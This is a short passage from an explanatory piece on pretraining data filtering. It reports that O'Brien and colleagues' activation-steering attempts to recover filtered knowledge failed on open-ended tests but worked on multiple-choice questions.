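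Filtering has the strongest evidence of a lasting difference in what the model contains. O'Brien and colleagues also searched for changes to the models' activations that would bring out the missing answers. These changes failed on the test without visible options but worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they taught the models general tricks for choosing between options. No one has yet examined in detail how a filtered model differs inside from one whose knowledge is only hidden, although O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly for that purpose. Their filtering made the models durably ignorant of one subject, which would not stop a model from helping with harmful requests it knows how to answer.
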